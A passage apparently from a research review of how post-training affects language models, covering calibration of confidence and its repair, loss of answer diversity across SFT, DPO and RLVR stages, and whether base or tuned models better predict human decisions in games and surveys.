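Besides changing the template, the bare prompt dropped the instruction to reply with only a name. Contrary to the paper's description, it also lacked the base prompt's instruction and two worked examples. A tuned model given just "Q:" and "A:" may answer in a full sentence. Ordinary words in that sentence often have probabilities of 70% to 85%, which can pull the mean below 95% even if the model is just as sure of the name.

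This effect can be large. A Mistral SFT checkpoint that wrote about 10 to 13 tokens per answer made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. When the threshold was lowered to 80%, the SFT checkpoint made 1,473 and the base model made 1,341. Single-letter answers avoid the problem, so the 17% share that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for the template is more reliable, at least for multiple-choice questions.

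The best evidence in *The Alignment Paradox* on preference tuning itself comes from the four stages of Tülu 3 8B, whose answers stayed about three tokens long. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the count rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. DPO added 363 of the 789 extra errors, more than SFT or RLVR but less than half. Accuracy among answers above the confidence threshold fell from 96% in the base model to 92% after SFT, 88% after DPO and 87% after RLVR.

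Huang and colleagues trace DPO's effect to its loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training always pushes the model to be more confident. They gave a tuned Mistral-7B model further DPO training, and its confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. When they capped the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain, the count after eight passes was 1,559. After one pass, though, the cap prevented only 39 errors. The unbounded loss seems to matter mainly in long training runs, and even then Qwen3-8B didn't show runaway growth.

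### Restoring calibration

If a repair restores a tuned model's calibration using that model alone, the model still has information about when it is likely to be wrong. A repair that uses the base model for every answer doesn't show this, because the information could be coming from the base model.

Tan and colleagues compared several methods for repairing calibration on the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The table shows averages across the three models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

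| Method | Needed besides the tuned model | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Nothing | 0.242 | 0.256 | 0.483 |
| Stated confidence | Nothing | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.315 |
| P(True) | Nothing | 0.221 | 0.234 | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling | Questions with known answers | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| BaseCal, projection | Base model in training, then only its output layer | 0.070 | 0.191 | 0.286 |
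| BaseCal, re-evaluation | Full base model | 0.057 | 0.182 | 0.264 |

The clearest evidence that tuned models keep their knowledge of uncertainty comes from temperature scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit one number that rescales all of the model's probabilities. On TriviaQA, this improved the tuned model's Brier score from 0.256 to 0.183, almost exactly the 0.182 obtained by asking the base model to score the same answers. The tuned model's rescaled probabilities were therefore about as informative as the base model's. By the definitions used here, this is close to a suppressed ability, because adjusting the overall scale can't add information about which new questions are hard.

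A temperature that calibrates a model on one set of questions doesn't transfer well to others. For Llama, ECE was on average 0.089 higher when the temperature came from a different dataset. A temperature that corrects overconfidence on easy questions leaves too much of it on hard ones. The tuned model's confidence scores still indicate which answers are more doubtful, but converting those scores into reliable percentages requires outside information.

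**Stated confidence** needs no fitting. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for RLHF models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, confidence stated in words was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often cutting ECE by about half. Newer results are weaker. Across the five datasets that Tan and colleagues used, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 13 of 15 comparisons, but average ECE fell only from 0.370 to 0.287. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had a slightly worse Brier score than token probabilities.

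Post-training may improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence while worsening the calibration of its token probabilities. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.300 after SFT to 0.227 after DPO and 0.205 after RLVR. Tan and colleagues think the success of asking a model for its confidence depends on how well it follows instructions, so the improvement could come from better instruction following rather than better knowledge of its own uncertainty.

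By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models stated their confidence less accurately than base models. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat template. But the models had to rate each of the four options in turn, so three of every four answers they rated were wrong. A tendency to approve of any proposed answer worsens calibration much more in this test than in one that asks only about the model's own choice.

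### Answers presented as the model's own

In the same study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

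The paper proposes presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. This fix uses only the tuned model, and it lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. The improvement doesn't show that the model's confidence again distinguished doubtful answers from reliable ones, because when three-quarters of the proposed answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence across the board improves ECE. The paper found no clear general difference in how the models' confidence behaved on correct and incorrect answers.

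Attributing the answers to the user reduced the model's overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Some of the difference may be due to wording, since the prompt for stated percentages asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The experiment still shows that part of a tuned model's stated overconfidence depends on its role in the conversation, and that a user can reduce it without changing the weights.

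Asking the question in different words is another repair that needs no base model. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, took one answer to each of six paraphrases instead of six answers to one wording. They report that this made uncertainty a better guide to errors without reducing accuracy. They call this calibration, but they measured AUROC, which shows how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether the percentages are correct.

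### Using the base model and the hidden states

BaseCal's simpler version gives the tuned model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. It needs no labelled answers, but because the base model does the scoring, its success doesn't show whether the tuned model kept its own knowledge of uncertainty. Any miscalibration in the base model also carries over to the scores. On Natural Questions, the method's ECE was still 0.264, so by this measure the base models were far from calibrated on those answers.

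In BaseCal's other version, Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states, the numbers from which it computes its token probabilities, to the base model's hidden states on the same text. After training, the only part of the base model they needed was its output layer, which they used to compute probabilities from the tuned model's mapped states. The results were nearly as good as re-evaluation, and average ECE was practically unchanged on datasets the map had not been trained on.

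The map contains no information about a new question, so the information that separates doubtful answers from safe ones must come from the tuned model's hidden states. This supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that calibration information is still recoverable after post-training, but it doesn't show that all of it survived. On Qwen2.5 7B, the projection had an ECE of 0.139 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.112 for re-evaluation.

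On MMLU, the hidden states of some models seem to hold more information about uncertainty than their rescaled probabilities do. Tan and colleagues also tested an earlier method, DACA, which chooses a temperature for the tuned model using the questions on which it agrees with the base model. For Llama, the Brier score was 0.180 with DACA, 0.150 with the projection and 0.147 for the base model. For OLMo 2, the scores were 0.190, 0.177 and 0.172. In these two models, tuning did more than rescale the output probabilities, and the projection closed most of the gap that remained between DACA and the base model. But for Qwen, the projection scored 0.166, slightly worse than DACA's 0.162.

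Huang and colleagues tested the hidden states more directly, although their method relied on labelled answers. They trained simple classifiers on these states to separate 2,000 correct answers from 2,000 wrong ones, all with at least 95% confidence. In a late layer, AUROC was 0.81 for the Mistral base model and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. Heavy preference training therefore left this signal almost intact in high-confidence answers, where the output probabilities are least useful.

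A model can have a signal that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. When the tuned Mistral model made confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 among all possible tokens. On PopQA's more obscure questions, the median rank was 42. Restoring calibration would let the model say it is unsure on questions like these, but it would often have no better answer.

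## Why do tuned models give less varied answers, and is the variety recoverable?

Tuned models tend to give less varied answers than base models when asked the same question many times. This is partly an improvement, because the tuned models have stopped making some mistakes. But they may also have stopped giving some good answers, and a single measure of variety can't distinguish between the two.

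### Wording, meaning and correct answers

Suppose a user asks a model to name a country in South America. The answers "Peru" and "One example is Peru" differ only in wording, while "Peru" and "Chile" differ in meaning and are both correct. "Portugal" adds variety in meaning but not among correct answers, so a model that stops giving it has improved. If a model used to name ten South American countries and now always gives "Brazil", it has lost variety among correct answers.

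Karouzos and colleagues measured wording by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a model's answers, with an adjustment for length. For meaning, they used a network that converts each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Their main score is

D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, so D is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. A second measure, the Vendi score, turns these similarities into an effective number of different answers. If 8 of 16 answers are copies of one text and the other 8 are copies of an unrelated text, D is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. Neither measure accounts for quality, so when a base model drifts from the question into an advertisement, that counts as variety.

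### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were much less varied, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Because the study compared RLHF models with SFT models rather than base models, it isolates the effect of preference tuning better than most published pairs do.

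*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on tasks where predictability is a fault. When asked for random numbers, tuned models favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. A player who picks moves at random with equal probability can't be beaten on average, but if a model plays rock 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 80% of rounds and loses 10%. In creative writing, the base models were more original and the tuned models more pleasant to read. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

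Tuning seems to reduce variety more in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B parameters and of Llama 3 from 1B to 70B. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes. The paper measured variety as the entropy of these labels, which is higher when stories are spread evenly over many values. Variety increased with model size among the base models but decreased among the tuned ones.

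Sameness of style across different prompts is harder to attribute to tuning. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared the style of their continuations with that of the human continuation. Most models shifted the style in similar directions, for example from personal, interactive prose towards denser, more informational prose. But some models reproduced the original style closely, and the shared direction could come from pretraining data or architecture. Because recent base models may have been trained on other models' output, Milička and colleagues treated OpenAI's older davinci-002 as their most important base model.

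### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers varied in meaning at each of the 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints described earlier. Their 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions on which people hold different values. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line of models | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
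|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RLVR directly on the base model) | – | – | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of its variety at SFT, before any preference tuning. Because the Instruct line started from the Think SFT checkpoint, its own SFT stage raised variety, from 38% of the base level to 62%. Preference tuning with DPO then removed 23 points by itself, more than a third of the variety the Instruct model had left. In the Think line, which had much less variety to lose, DPO removed only 4 points.

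The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety (93%) because training changed them so little, so their result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself preserves variety. They answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

The final Think and Instruct models lost variety of meaning but not of wording. For stories, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The wording score may have started low partly because base models repeat themselves. The judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so someone who wants a single story is better off with a tuned model.

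Temperature doesn't explain the gap. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's D was only 11% lower on average at the shared settings than at its recommended ones, so using the recommended settings would have slightly widened its lead.

### How much of the loss was mistakes

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed D for all 16 answers to each question and then for just the correct ones, using only questions with at least two correct answers. Dividing the drop in D among correct answers by the drop among all answers gives the share of the loss that comes from less variety among correct answers. The rest comes from removing varied mistakes.

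For example, D for Think on GSM8K fell by 0.121 over all answers (from 0.172 to 0.051) and by 0.085 among correct ones (from 0.135 to 0.050), so about 70% of the loss was narrowing. Since each GSM8K problem has one right answer, the correct solutions became more alike in how they reached or explained it.

The next table shows the final Instruct model's scores on four tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and MBPP and HumanEval test programming. The last two columns give the share calculated from these scores and the share stated in the paper's text.

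| Task | Base: D, all / correct | Instruct: D, all / correct | Narrowing, calculated | Narrowing, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all maths) |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two columns disagree most on MBPP. The 38% stated for narrowing is exactly the share that the scores give for the removal of mistakes, so the text may have swapped the two. If so, narrowing accounts for most of the lost variety on MBPP as well. IFEval has the highest share from narrowing by either calculation, which makes sense because thousands of different responses can satisfy the same formatting rule.

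The HumanEval figure is weak evidence. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once, so the variety of its correct programs could be measured on at most 23 of the 164 problems, presumably easy ones with few sensible solutions. Its first-try score was 1.6%, so low that formatting may have caused many of the failures.

GSM8K gives the best case for calling less variety an improvement. The base model got 56% right on the first try and Think got 93%, but every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. So the base model could already solve nearly everything the tuned model could, and tuning made it do so reliably. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score to 80.4%, because its wrong answers varied while its correct answers agreed. Doing the same for Think added only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers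 were nearly identical.

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, shows the opposite. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 tries on 28.5% of questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Extra tries don't help if a model keeps giving the same misconception. Some of the base model's extra successes may be lucky guesses, but the tuned models didn't make up for the loss with better first answers, which were right 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model.

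For questions with one right answer, if first-try accuracy rises and the model solves as many problems as before when given many tries, tuning has removed mistakes. If the model solves fewer problems in many tries, as happened in many of the RLVR experiments, it has lost usable competence. In rock-paper-scissors, variety is part of the skill, so a predictable player is a worse one. Stories fall in between, since one reader may be happy with the plot the model writes most often, but a teacher who needs thirty different stories for a class would not be.

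The loss of variety is more troubling on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. If the missing answers expressed views that reasonable people hold, the model represents those people less well. But D doesn't measure which views disappeared, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model could score high on variety while omitting important viewpoints, or score low while keeping them.

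### Counting different answers from Qwen3-14B

In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) put 200 TruthfulQA questions to the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each, and grouped similar answers. On average, the base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 groups, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one.

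The grouping method makes these numbers hard to trust. It breaks each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and groups two answers if they share at least 40% of the distinct pairs found in either. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share 7 of 20 pairs, or 35%, so they count as different. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share 14 of 26, or 54%, so they count as the same. The method can therefore mistake differences in a base model's wording for different beliefs, and miss real disagreement between a tuned model's answers because they share a sentence pattern.

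The measured variety also depends on answer length, which the main experiments capped at 40 tokens. On a sample of 50 questions, the tuned model's answers formed 3.02 groups on average at that limit and 8.30 at 200 tokens, close to the base model's 9.26. The larger number isn't necessarily more accurate, because longer answers share fewer character pairs even when they make the same point. Liu also tried using text vectors to group answers by meaning, and this put all ten answers in one group on 79% of TruthfulQA's 790 questions. This suggests that the tuned model's answers are even more alike than the character method shows.

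But the paper's check on that method gives results that move in the wrong direction. If two answers must be more similar to be grouped together, all the answers should fall into a single group less often, yet the reported share rises from 60% to 92% as the similarity threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The character method's results have the same problem. Until someone explains this, the Qwen result is decent evidence that tuning narrowed the model's short answers but poor evidence of how much.

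Qwen is also an extreme case. With the same method and questions, the tuned Mistral-7B averaged 7.87 groups and a tuned 3B Llama model averaged 7.27. In another line of Mistral models, the average fell from 9.28 groups to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. The two drops are almost equal, though Liu blames DPO more than SFT based on these models. DPO also raised the share of questions with a single group from 1.5% to 4%, but that increase is only about five questions. In the Tülu 3 line, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT and rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR.

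### Why tuning narrows the answers

At the KL-regularised optimum, even small differences in reward can make some answers much more likely relative to others. With β at 0.05, if one story scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, sad ones can become rare. Rewards for correct answers can similarly narrow the choice of method. In the Instruct line, the RLVR stage reduced variety on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level, while accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

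Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this "typicality bias" and reports finding it in preference data. Suppose the reward equals an answer's quality plus α times its log-probability under the starting model, log p₀(y|x). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 3, so three equally good answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. The bias therefore reduces variety even among answers that raters would call equally good. This explanation fits the losses that Kirk and colleagues found after RLHF, but it can't explain a loss during SFT, where no one compares answers.

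Narrow training data can explain the variety lost during SFT. The Think line's SFT examples came from two related reasoning models, while the Instruct line's came from more sources and raised variety again. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including whether they contain reasoning. Springer and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained 2.5B-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the models' own stories followed the variety in their training data.

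Variety also fell as models fitted the SFT data more closely and as the number of examples grew. Larger models fit the data better, which helps explain why they lose more variety. Adding more examples from the same limited sources can therefore reduce variety further.

In Olmo 3, the Think line seems to lose variety mainly because of narrow training data, while preference tuning explains much of the Instruct line's loss. The two lines still ended with similar variety, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that broader data may delay the loss without changing how much variety is lost in the end.

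### Asking for several answers

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to seek more variety, but it helps only a little. When Liu raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% to 38%. Springer and colleagues found that beyond a certain temperature, stories from ordinary tuned models got worse without becoming more varied. This doesn't rule out sharpening as a cause, because sharpening whole answers is different from sharpening one token at a time, as the earlier comparison with power sampling showed. A higher temperature therefore can't simply reverse the sharpening of whole answers.

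*Verbalized Sampling* instead changes the request, asking for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model that favors typical replies will give the most typical joke when asked for one, but it will give more varied jokes when asked for a distribution, because a typical reply to that request is a list with some range. The paper reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. According to Liu, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

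The request contains no jokes, so the additional ones must come from the tuned model. By the definitions used here, that part of the variety was suppressed rather than lost. However, a model can avoid repeating jokes within a list but not across separate samples, so a fair comparison would ask the base model for a list too. The probabilities the model states also needn't match how often it would give each answer.

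Springer and colleagues tested a similar method, without the probabilities. They asked tuned models for several stories in one conversation and told them to make the stories different. The stories became more varied, but still less varied than the base models'. Having the model brainstorm ideas first didn't close the gap either. The remaining gap could be a real loss, or a better request might reduce it.

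### Removing the template or the reasoning

The chat template may trigger a narrow style of answer. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that templates made story completions and other open-ended outputs more alike, even at high temperatures, and that minimal formatting gave the most varied text. Removing the template adds no content, so any good answers that return were suppressed. But a tuned model may also ramble or ignore the request without its template, and that counts as variety too. Yun and colleagues also found that using the same format in training and testing was important for tasks such as GSM8K and IFEval, so dropping the template can hurt performance.

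Making the Think model answer without reasoning first had little effect on variety in most tasks, but summaries were an exception in the scores Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Summaries of | D: base | D: Think | D: Think, no reasoning | Preferred to reference summary: Think | Preferred: Think, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
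| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Removing the reasoning recovered 84% of the lost variety for Reddit posts, and 69% and 21% for the two kinds of news article. The summaries also became much worse, so at least some of the recovered variety is probably the return of mistakes. Measuring variety among only the good summaries would show how much was worth recovering. The result also weakens the paper's broader claim that no change at the time of use can fix the narrowing. The paper tested only one such change, removing the reasoning.

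### Annotated training

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety during training. They inserted short descriptions before passages of the pretraining text, giving features such as the topic, setting and people involved. During SFT, each example answer also came with a description, but the model was not trained to predict the description. It therefore learned to write good answers that fit a description without narrowing the range of descriptions it would produce. The finished model first writes a description and then an answer that matches it.

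The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch. These are the entropy scores for their stories.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotated training, description skipped at use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Annotated training closed 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model at 2.5B parameters, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about a point and a half of ordinary SFT's, so the variety did not come from a general loss of ability. The models are small, and some of their sample stories are clumsy. In one, the crime rate soars and is "followed by a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The experiment used only SFT, so it doesn't show whether the variety would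 survive preference tuning.

The last two rows of the table compare the same weights with and without the description. Skipping the description lowered the 2.5B model's score from 8.30 to 7.01, almost to the level of ordinary SFT. A model can therefore be capable of writing a wide range of stories and still produce a narrow range when it has to start writing immediately.

Other tuned models may not have kept their range. When Springer and colleagues started from an ordinary base model and added descriptions only during SFT, variety stayed close to the ordinary SFT level. At 1B parameters, the score was 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. Annotated training therefore has to begin in pretraining and can't restore variety to an existing tuned model.

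## Are base models better at predicting what people do?

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. A good stand-in gives the answers people would give, including unfair and mistaken ones. Preference tuning instead rewards answers that people like, so base models might be better at predicting human behaviour. They seem to be better in repeated games, but the evidence from surveys and single decisions is mixed.

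### Reading and scoring a prediction

Shapira and colleagues' study of 120 pairs is the largest comparison. It covers 23 model families and 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value each round. In negotiation, they haggle over a price, and the person can walk away and deal with someone else. In persuasion, a seller makes claims about a new product in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy. In the matrix games, two players play ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The opponents were all language models, though the participants didn't know this for certain.

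For each decision, the prompt contains the rules, the person's role and the game so far, and ends with an unfinished answer field. The prediction comes from the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, rescaled to sum to 100%. If a model gives "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with the rest on other words, it predicts a 60% chance of acceptance. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and what people did, with acceptance coded as 1 and rejection as 0. A negative correlation means the model's predicted chance of acceptance is higher, on average, when people reject than when they accept.

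A perfect forecaster would score well below 1, because people facing the same offer choose differently. Suppose the decisions fall into four equal groups, in which people accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these rates would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the actual decisions. Many of the base models' bargaining scores, which were between 0.3 and 0.45, may therefore be better than they look.

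Shapira and colleagues used two filters. The first, described earlier, requires both models to put at least 80% of their probability on permitted answers. The second drops a pair of models from a game if both models' correlations are below 0.3, so that comparisons between two poor predictors don't count. The base models won 380 of 480 comparisons without any filter (3.8 to 1), 284 of 334 with the first filter alone (5.7 to 1) and 213 of 235 with both (9.7 to 1). The base models therefore have an advantage even without the filters, but the filters make it look larger.

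The 120 pairs are also not fully independent. Qwen models make up 32 of them, and three Code Llama instruct models each appear twice, once against a general base model and once against a version specialised in Python. The study also calls a model "aligned" if it has had any post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Repeated games and single decisions

Each cell below gives the number of pairs in which the base model predicted better, then the number in which the tuned model did. Each model received its own prompt format. Shapira and colleagues filtered the pairs separately for each column, so the columns don't add up.

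| Task | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 : 1 | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 : 13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 : 57 | – | – |
| Lotteries | 28 : 62 | – | – |

The base models' advantage in repeated games shrinks but remains when both models get the same prompt format. It also grows with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation rises from 0.22 for models under 3B parameters to 0.36 for those of 14B or more. The gap in matrix games is much smaller, 0.04 to 0.11, despite the 81 wins.

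Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did when there were no earlier rounds to draw on. They beat base models 4.1 to 1 on one-shot matrix games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries, in which people chose between two gambles. They also predicted the first round of bargaining better, but their leads in the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance.

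The one-shot result needs checking. In the paper's table of individual results, every correlation on these games is close to zero and below 0.2, for both base and tuned models. The second filter should have removed all of these pairs, yet the paper reports 71 valid ones. The table may contain an error, or it may describe a different version of the test.

The lottery result depends on the model family. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7B parameters, the base model predicted better in 12 and the tuned model in 2, with 2 ties. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.19 before tuning to 0.67 after. A correlation that low on simple gambles suggests that the base model had trouble with the task itself, so part of the tuned models' overall lead probably comes from better elicitation.

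### Do tuned models predict what people approve of?

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning gives models a "normative bias". Raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so the tuned model predicts how people ought to behave. The bias does little harm in simple settings where people mostly follow the norm, but over many rounds people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. They support this by reporting that people's choices in the one-shot games correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Tuned models' predictions correlate with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28.

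This argument uses "normative" to mean both equilibrium play and behaviour that people consider fair. The two differ in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to defect but raters are supposed to reward cooperation. Yet tuned models beat base models 57 to 14 on games of this type. If they did so by moving towards the equilibrium, they moved away from what most people would call fair.

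Equilibrium also does not describe people especially well in one-shot games. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for about 38% of the variation in their choices. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that Nash equilibrium often fails to describe human play, even among professional game theorists.

A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing a record of past decisions. Someone who has defected three times in a row will probably defect again, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting this. In bargaining and negotiation, a person's earlier decisions are all refusals, because accepting ends the game, but their counteroffers still show what they might accept. Post-training instead teaches a model to respond to the current situation. This would explain, without appealing to norms, why base models predict better after the first round.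 Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but at most five pairs passed the filters, too few to test this explanation.

Tuned models keep at least one human habit that depends on earlier results. In rock-paper-scissors, they become more confident in their next move after a win or a tie than after a loss, which *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* describes as common human behaviour. But this result concerns how the models themselves play, and a model that plays somewhat like a person may still be unable to predict what a person will do.

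### Could overconfidence explain the gap?

Tuned models tend to be overconfident, which can lower a correlation even when a model ranks the decisions correctly. In the example with four groups, suppose a tuned model predicts acceptance rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 99% instead of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The order is the same, but the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.35. It falls much further, to about 0.06, if the model predicts 99% for only one decision in a hundred, taken from the group that accepts most often, and about 1% for all the others.

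Overconfidence stretches a model's probabilities without changing their order. If people accept more often where the model's probability is higher, this can weaken the correlation but cannot make it negative. Several large tuned models, however, have clearly negative correlations in bargaining.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | −0.27 |
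| Mistral Small 24B | 0.32 | −0.31 |

These models tend to favour acceptance in the wrong cases, so they are doing more than exaggerating a correct forecast. The first-round results also count against overconfidence as the main explanation, because it would have to make predictions worse only in later rounds, when the game has a history.

It could still account for much of the gap in pairs where the tuned model's correlation is positive but small. Researchers could measure how much by calculating AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, or by rescaling the probabilities on one set of games and testing them on another. Shapira and colleagues report neither, although both could be calculated from the existing predictions.

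### Could tuned models be answering for themselves?

The standard prompt puts the model in the participant's role, so a tuned model may choose the move it would recommend instead of the one a person would make. To test this, Shapira and colleagues asked the models to predict what a participant had decided. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models won 105 to 3 with this wording and 101 to 5 with the standard one. They won 92 to 5 when the model was cast as an outside observer, and 100 to 6 when it was told that the participant's aim was personal gain.

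So asking for a prediction does not by itself close the gap. Win counts can't show whether the gap narrowed, since a tuned model whose correlation rose from −0.3 to 0.2 would still lose to a base model at 0.4. All of these prompts also required an immediate one-word decision, so a tuned model could not reason about the person first or state how likely each choice was. Evidence from surveys suggests that this matters a great deal.

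### Predicting survey answers

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the distribution of answers that 22 groups of Americans give to opinion questions. Its main measure is the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. It measures how much probability must move between options, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If everyone in a group answers "very likely", predicting "somewhat likely" gives a smaller distance than predicting "very unlikely".

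One pair, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, was tested before and after training on about 3,200 other survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The training target was each group's real distribution of answers.

| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Tuned model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
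| Base model after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Tuned model after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Resampling the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

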